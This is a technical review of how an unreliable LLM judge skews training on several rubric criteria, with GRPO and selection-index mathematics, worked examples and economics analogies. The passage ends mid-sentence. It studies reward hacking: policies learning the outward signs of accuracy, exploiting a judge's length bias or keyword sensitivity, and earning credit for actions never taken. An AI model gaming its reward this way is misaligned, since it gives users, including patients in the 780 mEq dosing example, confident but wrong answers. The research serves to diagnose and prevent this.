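# Unequal judge reliability and what models learn from training on several criteria

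## What the claim says and how training on several criteria works

Developers often train language models on a reward that adds up scores on several criteria, such as accuracy, completeness, clarity and safety. A judge, which can be a person or another model, scores each response on each criterion. Judges detect some of these qualities much better than others. Researchers disagree about how this affects the model during training, and about whether giving more weight to the criteria that a judge scores reliably would help or harm it.

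*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a medical question from its training data that illustrates the problem. A 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kg has severe metabolic acidosis, and the model must state how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 to begin with, because rapid correction can harm the patient. Suppose a model writes a clear answer that explains the formula, shows the arithmetic, lists what to monitor and recommends all 780. A judge scores it on clarity, completeness and factual accuracy, with equal weights. The judge can assess clarity from the text alone, and completeness almost as easily by checking for a formula, a dose and a monitoring plan. To assess accuracy, the judge must know that the full dose is unsafe. A judge without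 that knowledge sees correct arithmetic and passes the answer on all three criteria.

The claim is that, at equal nominal weights, training on an unequally reliable judge improves clarity and completeness more than accuracy. A criterion's nominal weight is the number the designer assigns to it. Its effective weight is how much the expected reward rises when a response truly meets the criterion, given the judge's errors, and it can be far smaller than the nominal weight. This matters because designers use weights to express priorities. Gunjal and colleagues hold that factual correctness must outweigh stylistic clarity, and write that "Assigning weights to criteria ensures this prioritization". If the claim about unequal reliability is right, assigning weights does not ensure that correctness counts for more.

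The three qualities also differ in how much a judge has to check. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, treats them as separate axes. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) defines accuracy to include agreement with current clinical knowledge and appropriately expressing uncertainty where the evidence is unclear. Completeness means that the essential information is there, and communication quality means that the intended user can follow it.

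### From judgments to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) came first, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect people's choices between pairs of responses and fit a reward model to those choices. Third, they have the language model, called the policy in reinforcement learning, generate responses, and they adjust it to favor those the reward model scores highly.

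A reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single score, r, for a response. The standard assumption, called the Bradley-Terry model, is that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

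The criteria in this scheme are hidden. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the example of someone asking who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions change and suggests checking a recent source. The rater prefers the second answer, which is more up to date, longer and more careful in tone, but the label does not record which of these qualities led to the preference. A reward model can fit that label by rewarding any of them. Detection can therefore be unequal both in what raters notice and in what the reward model learns from their choices.

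Developers also add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, partly because, as Liu and colleagues explain, an unconstrained policy may exploit weaknesses in the reward model. The penalty limits this drift but does not correct the reward model's scores.

Rubric-based reinforcement learning brings the criteria into the open. A rubric is the full list of criteria, with weights, for scoring responses to a prompt. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, and another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge them. In their explicit version, the judge returns yes or no on each criterion, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all of them. (In the implicit version the judge reads the whole rubric and returns one rating from 1 to 10, so nobody can see how it weighed the parts.)

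The rubric for the bicarbonate question gives 5 points for the correct formula, 5 for recommending about 150 milliequivalents, 4 for explaining why the first dose is partial, and 2 for an optional remark on the base deficit. The tidy but dangerous answer should lose the 5 points for the dose and probably the 4 for the explanation, out of 22 positive points. The rubric's writer has made part of accuracy easy to check by specifying a particular number. That works for errors the writer foresaw, but a false statement elsewhere in the answer loses no points unless another criterion covers it and the judge recognises it as false.

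### How the reward changes the model

Much of the work on rubrics uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, 16 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. It then makes responses above the average more probable and those below it less probable. The policy therefore learns only from differences within the group. If a judge gives all 16 responses the same verdict on a criterion, that criterion does not affect the comparison, whatever its weight.

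A made-up example illustrates the consequences for a group of four responses scored on three equally weighted criteria. The brackets show each reward's distance from the group average.

| Response | Clear | Complete | Accurate | Reward if the judge detects all three | Reward if the judge passes everything on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no | 0.67 (+0.17) | 1.00 (+0.33) |
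| B | yes | no | yes | 0.67 (+0.17) | 0.67 (0) |
| C | no | yes | yes | 0.67 (+0.17) | 0.67 (0) |
| D | no | no | no | 0.00 (−0.50) | 0.33 (−0.33) |

With the judge that detects everything, training reinforces A, B and C equally. Each quality is present in two of those three, so all of them become more common at the same rate. With the judge that cannot detect accuracy, training reinforces only A, which is clear, complete and wrong. It discourages only D, which is also wrong, so the two effects cancel and accuracy gains nothing, despite holding a third of the nominal weight. Clarity and completeness gain about 22% more than they did with the first judge. The distances of the clear responses add up to a third with either judge, as do those of the complete ones, but the second judge's rewards are less spread out, so GRPO divides by a smaller standard deviation (0.24 against 0.29). This is the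 extreme case, since most judges detect accuracy some of the time. For those judges, the claim predicts a weak push toward accuracy.

Best-of-n selection applies the same pressure without any training. The model writes n responses, the judge scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The judge that cannot detect accuracy would pick A from the group above every time. Raising n increases the pressure. Researchers can therefore use best-of-n to study what a judge selects for, separately from the effects of learning, with little compute.

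### Three kinds of judge error

Random error appears when the same judge scores the same response more than once and gives different verdicts. Asked five times whether an answer justifies its partial dose, a judge might return yes, no, yes, yes, no. *RAR²* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) models this by giving each response a fixed probability of passing. Verdicts then vary both because responses differ in that probability and because each verdict is partly due to chance. One verdict per response is not enough to separate these two sources of variation, so a criterion can seem to distinguish good responses from bad when the judge is merely inconsistent.

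Insensitivity means the verdict hardly depends on the quality being judged. For example, the judge passes the bicarbonate answer on accuracy whether the dose is 150 or 780. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested for this by editing scientific claims. Some edits changed only the wording, while others changed what the claim asserted, for instance by turning "may improve" into "substantially and consistently improves". The judges' verdicts stayed steady when only the wording changed, as they should, but the judges also missed roughly two in three of the changes in meaning.

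A judge is biased when it systematically gives credit for some feature other than the quality it is meant to assess. Wolfe, in the overview *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, lists several known biases in language-model judges, including preferences for longer responses, for responses in a certain position in the prompt, and for the judge's own output. A biased judge might fail the 780 dose when it is given in a single line, but pass it at the end of ten confident paragraphs.

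Random flips, insensitivity and bias affect training differently. Random flips weaken the signal, but they partly average out over many prompts because they favour no particular kind of response. Insensitivity removes the signal. Bias rewards something other than the intended criterion, and more training moves the model further in that direction. Real judges have all three faults to some degree. For example, a judge that passes seven in ten answers on accuracy regardless of their content is both noisy and insensitive.

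### Reliability and validity

In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) borrow a distinction from measurement theory in the social sciences. Random errors affect a score's reliability, while systematic errors affect its validity, which is whether it tracks the quality it is meant to measure.

Reliability is the share of the variation in a judge's scores that reflects stable differences between responses. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a reliability of 0.7 as 70% true quality differences and 30% measurement error, but a stable difference may be one of length rather than quality. Averaging repeated verdicts raises reliability. If verdicts on the same response correlate at φ, the average of K verdicts has reliability Kφ/(1 + (K − 1)φ), so a φ of 0.3 gives 0.30 for one verdict and 0.68 for the average of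 five.

A judge can be reliable without being valid, and repeating its scoring doesn't fix that. A judge that scored accuracy by counting words would have a reliability of 1 but wouldn't measure accuracy at all. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a judge that was meant to count false assertions by AI agents but flagged any statement incompatible with the facts, including an agent's report of a teammate's mistake. Three capable judges produced the same mismatch under the same scoring. Improving either reliability or validity can even worsen the other. When Yin and colleagues made their judge choose the most probable next word every time, its verdicts became more stable, but its agreement with experts was more than 15% lower than when it reasoned at length.

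Reliability coefficients must also be interpreted carefully because they depend on the responses as well as the judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) computed a common one, KR-20, which measures how consistent a set of yes/no items are with one another. It was 0.5223 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.5231 for verdicts with no errors, so the low value reflected the set of responses rather than the judge's errors.

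To check validity, researchers need a reference judge, which is a stronger judge or panel that takes no part in the training reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) use three leading models from different companies and treat their judgments as a stronger reference, not as the truth. Human experts could serve instead, but Chehbouni and colleagues point out that human judgments of text often rest on vague or inconsistent definitions too.

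### Three outcomes and their rival explanations

"Training neglects accuracy" could mean three things. Accuracy might improve, but more slowly than clarity. It might get worse, so that the trained model gives more wrong doses than the model it started from. Or the model might learn the outward signs of accuracy, such as precise figures, the names of guidelines, and a warning about the danger of overcorrection in an answer that still gives the full dose.

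Imitation is possible because, according to Mahmoud and colleagues, developers optimise the policy to pass the rubric under the training judge's procedure, not to meet the goal behind the rubric. They describe judges that gave credit for content a response only implied, or for meeting one half of a two-part requirement. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" for a related error, in which the judge marks a criterion as met for an action the model never performed. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an optimiser that revised AI agents found that a judge was sensitive to keywords, although nothing in its history pointed to this, because copying the right words was an easier way to earn reward than being precise. The same incentive exists in RLHF, although that system was not an RLHF run.

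We can distinguish the outcomes by tracking the training judge's accuracy scores and a reference judge's accuracy scores for the same responses. In slow improvement, both scores rise, but less steeply than the scores for clarity. In deterioration, the reference judge's score falls below its starting value. In imitation, the training judge's score rises but the reference judge's does not. Imitation and deterioration can happen together, and neither can be established from the training judge's scores alone.

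Even a clean finding that accuracy lags would not convict the judge, because there are other reasons for a criterion to lag.

- **Difficulty.** The criterion may simply be harder to meet. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat criteria like exam questions, which differ in difficulty and in how sharply they separate strong responses from weak ones. If none of 16 responses gives a safe dose, a perfect judge has nothing to reinforce.
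- **Headroom.** The policy may already meet the criterion in nearly every response, which leaves no room to improve. *RuACT* (2026) follows both such saturated criteria and unreachable ones in medical data, and identifies 1,954 criteria as saturated before training began.
- **Weight.** The rubric's designer may have given the quality little weight, perhaps without noticing. Eight criteria about completeness and one about accuracy, all weighted equally, put eight times as much reward on completeness. A quality that the rubric omits has a weight of zero, and Mahmoud and colleagues rightly count such gaps separately from the judge's mistakes.

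Difficulty is the hardest of these to rule out because it tends to occur together with poor detection. Wolfe notes that judges struggle to evaluate answers to prompts they could not solve themselves, so the facts a policy gets wrong are often ones its judge cannot check. Finding that trained models improve least on accuracy therefore doesn't show whether poor detection is the cause. Mahmoud and colleagues used a more informative design, training the same starting policy on the same prompts and rubrics under a weak judge and a strong one. Difficulty, headroom and nominal weight start out identical in both runs, so a gap that opens between the runs on a particular criterion suggests that the judge is the cause.

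## Theory: how a judge's errors change the weight each criterion gets

A short calculation predicts how strongly a weak judge and a strong one push the same criterion. Take a criterion that a response either meets or fails, and a judge that answers yes or no. The judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of responses meeting the criterion that it passes. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failing responses that it passes anyway. Suppose the judge's mistakes depend only on whether the response meets the criterion, and write t = 1 if it does and t = 0 if it does not. The expected verdict is TPR in the first case and FPR in the second, so

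expected verdict = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × t.

Statisticians call the difference TPR − FPR Youden's index, or J. It is 1 for a judge that makes no mistakes, 0 for one that passes good and bad responses equally often, and negative for one that passes bad responses more often than good ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of imperfect automatic judges, uses the same formula for its basic model of judge error.

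Now add up several criteria, with nominal weight wₖ on criterion k:

expected reward = sum of wₖ × FPRₖ + sum of wₖ × Jₖ × tₖ.

The first sum is the same for every response to the prompt, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group average. In the second sum, truly meeting criterion k raises the expected reward by wₖ × Jₖ, which is the criterion's effective weight. The rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues trained on can also include undesirable properties, and a response earns credit when the judge finds such a property absent. Truly having the property lowers the expected reward by the same product.

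Suppose a judge of clarity has a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.05, and a judge of accuracy has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.70. The accuracy judge is a familiar kind, which rarely fails a correct answer but passes most incorrect ones. J is 0.90 for clarity and 0.20 for accuracy, so equal nominal weights become effective weights of 4.5 to 1. In the bicarbonate rubric, the 5 points for recommending the safe dose would be worth only 1 point at a J of 0.20, less than the 2 points for the optional remark on the base deficit, which would be worth 1.8 at a J of 0.90.

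A designer could easily overlook this, because a judge can agree with the truth often and still have a low J. If 90% of the policy's answers are accurate, the accuracy judge agrees with the truth on 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 84% of them. A judge that passed every answer would agree 90% of the time and have a J of zero. If only half the answers were accurate, the first judge's agreement would fall to 60%, though its error rates would be the same. Agreement mostly reflects how the judge treats the more common kind of response, while training depends on how differently it treats the two kinds.

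Asking the judge repeatedly does not restore the lost weight. Averaging the verdicts reduces noise but does not change their expected value, so J stays the same. Taking a majority vote can lower J. With five independent verdicts, the accuracy judge would pass 99% of accurate answers and 84% of inaccurate ones, and J would fall from 0.20 to 0.15.

### From one reward to several

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what J does over a whole training run when there is a single yes/no reward. They start from the advantage, the term for a response's reward once GRPO has normalised it within the group. On average, the advantage of a good response exceeds that of a bad one by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward. If p is the share of bad responses and η is the learning rate, then in the simplest case, with one kind of good response and one kind of bad,

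rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)².

Every factor on the right except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J decides the direction of learning. When J is above zero, bad responses die out; when it is zero, the policy drifts without improving; and when it is below zero, bad responses take over. The title refers to the first case, in which noise changes the rate of learning but not its fate. Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps needed. Because of the factor σ, the slowdown also depends on how many responses are correct. With false positive and false negative rates both at 25%, the formula gives half the noise-free speed when half the responses are correct, but a third of it when 90% are.

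To test this, they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write Python programs, and randomly flipped the unit tests' pass/fail results at fixed rates. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
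| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.2% |

The order matches the prediction, and the collapse just below zero is striking. But the runs lasted only 1,410 steps, too short to show whether the noisy ones would eventually have caught up, so only the mathematics supports that part of "rate, not fate".

Of the two runs with a J of 0.3, the one with false positives ended with the lower score. Rad and colleagues connect this with their formulas for the last stage of learning, but those formulas predict a better result for that run's judge, which had many false positives and no false negatives. Conditions at the start of training explain the difference better. For a problem that the policy solves 12.8% of the time, the judge with no false positives rewards few attempts, so σ is about 0.19 and J/σ is about 1.6. The judge with no false negatives rewards most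 attempts, so σ is about 0.44 and J/σ is about 0.7. The policy should therefore learn more than twice as fast at first from the judge with no false positives, at least in large groups.

The ratio of effective weights still holds when the reward adds up several criteria. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) point out in *CorrGRPO* that GRPO divides the summed reward by a single standard deviation, which depends on the variances of all the components and the covariances between them. Dividing by it scales the whole update without changing the relative weights, so a ratio of 4.5 to 1 stays 4.5 to 1. A criterion with a low J also loses some help it would have had as the only reward, because GRPO would then have divided by that criterion's standard deviation alone.

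The claim that a judge's errors don't change the final result is less secure. If the criteria are independent and training goes on long enough, clarity reaches its ceiling and accuracy, which is still improving slowly, can catch up. Developers usually stop training well before that. Many also penalise drift from the starting model, and Rad and colleagues show that with such a penalty the policy settles at a point that depends on J. Gupta and Joshi likewise conclude that random errors lower the final result when the training budget is fixed or a drift penalty applies.

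A simplified version, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose training maximises the expected reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model. If the criteria are independent in the starting model, the best achievable policy multiplies the odds of meeting criterion k by exp(wₖJₖ/β). If the policy starts out meeting each criterion half the time and w/β is 2.22 for both, then with the two judges above it ends up clear 88% of the time and accurate 61% of the time. Perfect judges would have brought both to 90%. The lag in accuracy is permanent here because 61% is the optimum.

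### Graded scores

Many judges return a grade, and random error in grades works differently. Plant and animal breeders have long had a formula for its effect, because they select parents on a weighted sum of several traits, called a selection index. *Efficiency of a Constrained Linear Genomic Selection Index* (Cerón-Rojas and Crossa, 2019) gives the expected gain in a trait as the selection intensity times the covariance between the trait and the index, divided by the index's standard deviation. Selection intensity is how many standard deviations above average the selected individuals are on the index. The formula assumes that the traits and the index are roughly normally distributed. Best-of-n is this kind of selection, and a GRPO step resembles it.

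For a judge, let the score on criterion k be the true quality plus a random error that averages zero and is unrelated to anything else. The reward is the weighted sum of the scores. If the criteria are independent, the only part of the reward that varies together with true quality k is wₖ times that quality. The covariance is therefore wₖ times the variance of the true quality, and

gain in criterion k = intensity × wₖ × true varianceₖ / standard deviation of the reward.

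The judge's error appears only in the denominator, which all criteria share. The formula for field measurements in *Identification of Spring Wheat with Superior Agronomic Performance under Contrasting Nitrogen Managements* has the same structure, with true covariances in the numerator and the spread of the observed index in the denominator. Unbiased random error on raw scores therefore slows improvement on every criterion by the same factor and does not shift training toward the criteria that the judge scores reliably.

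The result changes if the designer first standardises each score, dividing it by its criterion's standard deviation so that all criteria have the same spread. That standard deviation includes the judge's error, so the designer divides a noisy criterion by a larger number. The criterion's gain, measured in standard deviations of true quality, then scales with the square root of its reliability. The table shows the gains per unit of selection intensity for two equally weighted criteria with true variances of 1 and reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.3.

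| | Criterion with reliability 0.9 | Criterion with reliability 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No judge error | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Raw scores | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Standardised scores | 0.67 | 0.39 |

On raw scores, the errors in the second criterion cost the first a good deal of its progress. Standardising gives most of that back at the second criterion's expense. (Weighting each criterion by its reliability would tilt the gains further in the same direction.)

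This harm to other criteria is probably common. *RAR²* traces more than 40% of the learning signal in a HealthBench training run to criteria on which the judge gave unstable verdicts. The harm is also easy to mistake for dominance by the noisy criterion. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that when GRPO sums uncorrelated rewards, each reward's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by that of the total, and concludes that GRPO favours the rewards that vary most. Its remedy is a form of standardising. In the raw-score example, the noisy criterion has a correlation of 0.87 with the advantage and the reliable one only 0.50, yet true quality improves equally on both, because the noisy score's extra variance is random error, which the policy cannot learn to produce.

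Random errors in grades do not change the criteria's relative weights if they average zero, because the average difference between a good response's grade and a bad one's stays the same. Errors in yes/no verdicts cannot average zero in this way. A flip can only lower the verdict on a response that meets the criterion or raise it on one that fails, so random flips shrink the average difference from 1 to J. Standardising the verdicts does not fix this. If half the responses meet each criterion, the 4.5 to 1 ratio in the earlier example falls only to 3.6 to 1. The difference between grades can also shrink if the errors do not average zero, as when a judge reluctant to go below 6 out of 10 overrates poor answers.

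Training neglects poorly detected qualities when the judge randomly flips yes/no verdicts, when it bunches grades together on a raw scale, or when the designer standardises noisy grades. Unbiased noise on raw grades does not have this effect, because it slows learning on both the poorly detected criterion and the well-detected one.

The formula for graded scores also accounts for headroom, through the true variance of each criterion. A yes/no criterion that a share q of responses meet has a true variance of q(1 − q), which is 0.25 when half of them meet it and 0.09 when 90% do. If half the responses are clear and 90% are accurate, clarity's 4.5 to 1 advantage in effective weight becomes an initial advantage of 12.5 to 1 in the rate of gain. Attributing all of that to the judge would overstate the judge's part almost threefold.

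### Accurate judges that barely separate responses

Bunched grades can slow learning even when the judge never ranks two responses in the wrong order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this for a single reward model in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They focus on reward variance, which measures how widely the rewards spread over the responses that the policy is likely to write for a prompt. They prove that the time needed to reach any given improvement grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power −1/3, so an eightfold drop in variance doubles the minimum time. They also prove, for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable parameter for each possible output, that training can be arbitrarily slow with a reward model that ranks perfectly, while training with one that has almost no correct rankings can raise true quality quickly. This fast improvement happens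 when the inaccurate model gives one particular good response a far higher score than anything else.

The researchers used a strong reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth and trained a policy, Pythia-2.8B, on several imperfect reward models. They also built a perfectly accurate but uninformative reward model by squeezing ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. With all rewards on a common scale, its reward variance was 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the imperfect models. The policy improved much more slowly with it than with less accurate models. Across the reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass through the data correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

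Those correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of them made to be extreme, and they describe early training. With longer training on an imperfect reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could decline. The result still matters for rubrics, because a criterion's scores can be accurate but bunched together. Suppose a judge's clarity grades range from 3 to 9, but it gives every answer a 7 or an 8 for accuracy, always giving the better one the 8. The accuracy grades contain no ranking errors, yet they hardly affect the sum. This would not hurt best-of-n on accuracy alone, which depends only on the order, but it would hurt best-of-n on the sum. Standardising helps in this case because it widens the spread of the accuracy grades, but it creates a tilt when the judge's fault is random noise.

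Reward variance also depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues show that a reward model that works well for training one policy can work poorly for another, because it separates the first policy's responses but not the second's. An accuracy judge that can tell a wild guess from a sensible answer may be unable to tell a good dose from a slightly unsafe one, so its effective weight would fall as the policy improved. Its nominal weight would stay the same because, as Yazdani and colleagues put it, fixed points encode how much a criterion should count but not how strongly its verdict distinguishes the responses at hand.

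### Where the model breaks down

All of these results for several criteria assume that the criteria vary independently, which they seldom do. When criteria are correlated, each one also gains or loses from selection on the others. In the formula of Cerón-Rojas and Crossa, the gain in a trait is a sum over every trait in the index, each contributing its weight times its covariance with the trait in question. With the effective weights of 0.9 for clarity and 0.2 for accuracy, equal true variances, and a correlation of 0.5, clarity gains in proportion to 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.0, and accuracy in proportion to 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65. Clarity's advantage shrinks from 4.5:1 to about 1.5:1, and most of the gain in accuracy comes from the reward for clarity. If the correlation is negative, selection on one trait reduces the gain in the other. Cerón-Rojas and Crossa name this as a main problem with unconstrained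 indices, since the gain in a trait can be positive or negative.

Some criteria also depend on each other logically. In the programming tasks of Hu and colleagues, code must have valid syntax before it can compile, compile before it can run, and run before it can pass its tests, so rewarding an early step helps the model reach the later ones. A weighted sum ignores this order. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) says it "treats the rubric as an unordered checklist". Competition between criteria can further weaken the designer's control. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) analyses GRPO with a main reward and an auxiliary one, and reports that changing their weights affected when the auxiliary reward took over more than it affected where training ended.

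The other assumption is that the judge's errors depend only on whether the response meets the criterion. This fails even without any bias toward a style of writing, because error rates differ from prompt to prompt. An average J of 0.20 could mean 0.20 everywhere, or a perfect judge on a fifth of the prompts and a useless one on the rest. In the second case, accuracy would improve on that fifth as fast as it would with a perfect judge, and hardly at all elsewhere. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found something similar in code training with naturally incomplete tests. J was positive and, as Rad and colleagues' theory predicts, wrong programs did not become more common. But nearly half of the reward that leaked through gaps in the tests went to programs with real bugs, and those programs were concentrated on particular tasks.

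Errors do more harm when they depend on a feature of the response that the policy can change. Suppose half of the accurate responses and half of the inaccurate ones are long. The judge passes 90% of accurate answers at either length, 50% of short inaccurate answers and 90% of long inaccurate ones. Its overall TPR is still 0.90, its FPR 0.70 and J 0.20, so measuring these rates before training would not reveal that its errors depend on length. A policy that writes short, wrong answers can now raise its expected verdict by 0.4 either by getting the answer right or by making it longer, and length is usually easier to change. Once all the responses are long, the judge passes right and wrong answers equally often, so J for accuracy is zero and the policy stops learning about accuracy.

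In the studies Gupta and Joshi reviewed, whether the policy could learn to trigger an error mattered more than how often the judge was wrong. Rad and colleagues analyzed random flips, but Gupta and Joshi found no similar analysis of errors that depend on the response.

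## Theory: when poorly detected criteria get worse and not merely improve more slowly

By itself, a low but positive J only slows the improvement in accuracy. Accuracy falls below its starting level only if something that makes responses clearer also makes them less accurate. In the bicarbonate answer, explaining why the first dose is partial lengthens and complicates text that would otherwise read smoothly.

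The selection formula for correlated criteria gives how strong such a conflict must be for accuracy to decline. With equal nominal weights and equal true variances, the gain in accuracy is proportional to accuracy's J plus the correlation times clarity's J. With a perfect judge, both J values are 1, so this sum is 1 plus the correlation, which is never negative, and accuracy cannot decline. With the earlier J values of 0.2 for accuracy and 0.9 for clarity, accuracy declines once the correlation drops below −0.22. At a correlation of −0.5, a perfect judge would improve both qualities by 0.5, while the unequal judge improves clarity by 0.80 and reduces accuracy by 0.25.

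### Paying for one task out of two

Economists first worked out this problem for employees. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Opponents argued that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking to drill the basic skills on the exam.

In the model, an agent (the teacher) divides effort between tasks at a personal cost C, and the efforts bring the principal (the school) a benefit B. The principal cannot observe effort, so it pays a fixed sum plus a rate α for each unit of measured performance. The agent puts effort into each task until a little more would cost as much as it pays. Suppose test scores measure the teaching of basic skills, task 1, and nothing measures the teaching of higher-order thinking, task 2. The best rate to pay for test scores is then

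α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which additional effort on each task gets more costly as the agent does more of it, and C₁₂ is the rate at which effort on one task raises the cost of additional effort on the other. The agent's aversion to risk is r, and σ² is the variance of the random error in the test scores.

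The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much effort the agent withdraws from task 2 for each unit added to task 1. If both tasks are worth 1, the scores have no error and the ratio is 0.6, the best rate is 0.4. The school should pay less than half of what basic skills are worth to it, because a higher rate would lose more in thinking skills than it gained. Even with perfectly accurate scores, the best rate can be zero. But if the tasks are complements, so that work on one makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative. At a ratio of −0.6 the best rate is 1.6, and the school should pay more for test scores than basic skills are worth to it.

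Holmstrom and Milgrom's most extreme case is a contractor renovating a home. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail, and without any attention to detail the job is worthless. Because the contractor can shift effort freely between the two, any bonus for finishing on time draws all the effort away from detail, so the best contract is a fixed wage.

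That result assumes the contractor will do some work without a bonus. A policy that receives no reward doesn't change. If the judge cannot detect accuracy at all, weakening the reward for clarity can preserve the model's initial accuracy but cannot increase it.

Random error also matters less for a policy than for an employee. Random error lowers the best rate in the formula because a risk-averse employee wants compensation for unpredictable pay. Training maximises the expected reward, which corresponds to r = 0, so the error term disappears. This agrees with the earlier result that unbiased noise on raw grades does not make training favour the reliable criteria. The multitask problem arises from a low J instead.

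Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, applied the model to AI rewards. A designer can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly but has trouble rewarding it for accommodating other drivers. They argue that the designer may have to reward speed less than seems ideal so that the unreliable reward for accommodating other drivers can have its full effect, and that it is sometimes better to leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward. They reason by analogy with employment and did not test the argument on a trained system.

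Their advice conflicts with weighting criteria by how well the judge detects them. Multiplying each nominal weight by its J in the example above gives effective weights of 0.81 for clarity and 0.04 for accuracy, and accuracy then declines at any correlation below −0.05. Dividing by J makes the effective weights equal, and accuracy no longer declines at any correlation. Halving every weight has no effect under GRPO, which divides the reward by its standard deviation, so the designer has to change the weights relative to one another. Even reducing clarity's weight alone has no effect if clarity is the only criterion on which the verdicts differ. The designer would then have to drop clarity, stop training sooner or increase the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

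### Qualities missing from the reward

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens to attributes that the reward omits altogether. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world, the reward includes only some of them, and limited resources prevent all of them from rising together. The paper proves that if the optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the agent could lower it slightly to raise an attribute that the reward includes.

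Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers value ad revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total value of 16, that no attribute can go below zero, and that the reward covers only revenue and engagement. As the system trades away diversity and well-being evenly, total value at first rises, reaching 20 when all four attributes are at 5. But the reward can still grow, so optimisation continues until revenue and engagement are at 7.07 each and diversity and well-being are at zero. Total value is then 14.1, less than at the start. Diversity and well-being fall throughout, even while the total rises, so an overall score would not reveal the problem until late.

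Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the total loss has no limit, but these require an omitted attribute that can get worse almost indefinitely. A rubric criterion cannot be met less than 0% of the time, so the result about minimum values is the relevant one for rubrics.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is for the agent to leave the omitted attributes exactly as they were, so that any gain in reward is a real gain. A penalty for drifting from the starting model has a similar aim but restrains good changes as well as bad ones. The second is for a person to keep switching the reward to the attributes that matter most at the moment. They prove that this keeps total value rising as long as some attributes matter more than others, if the agent wastes no resources and changes things slowly enough for the person to react.

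### Wang and Huang's theorem

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) makes the broadest claim, that under any training method, neglect of unevaluated qualities is "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". The paper assumes that a response has N qualities, that the evaluation covers only K of them, and that the agent responds to the evaluation and has a fixed budget of effort. It also assumes that effort spent on one quality improves only that quality, with diminishing returns.

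The agent's drive toward each quality has two sources. A share λ comes from the reward, which puts weight rᵢ on quality i. The remainder comes from the designer's true values, wᵢ, which the agent has partly absorbed. The drive is therefore

λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a quality that the evaluation covers, and
(1 − λ)wᵢ for one that it does not.

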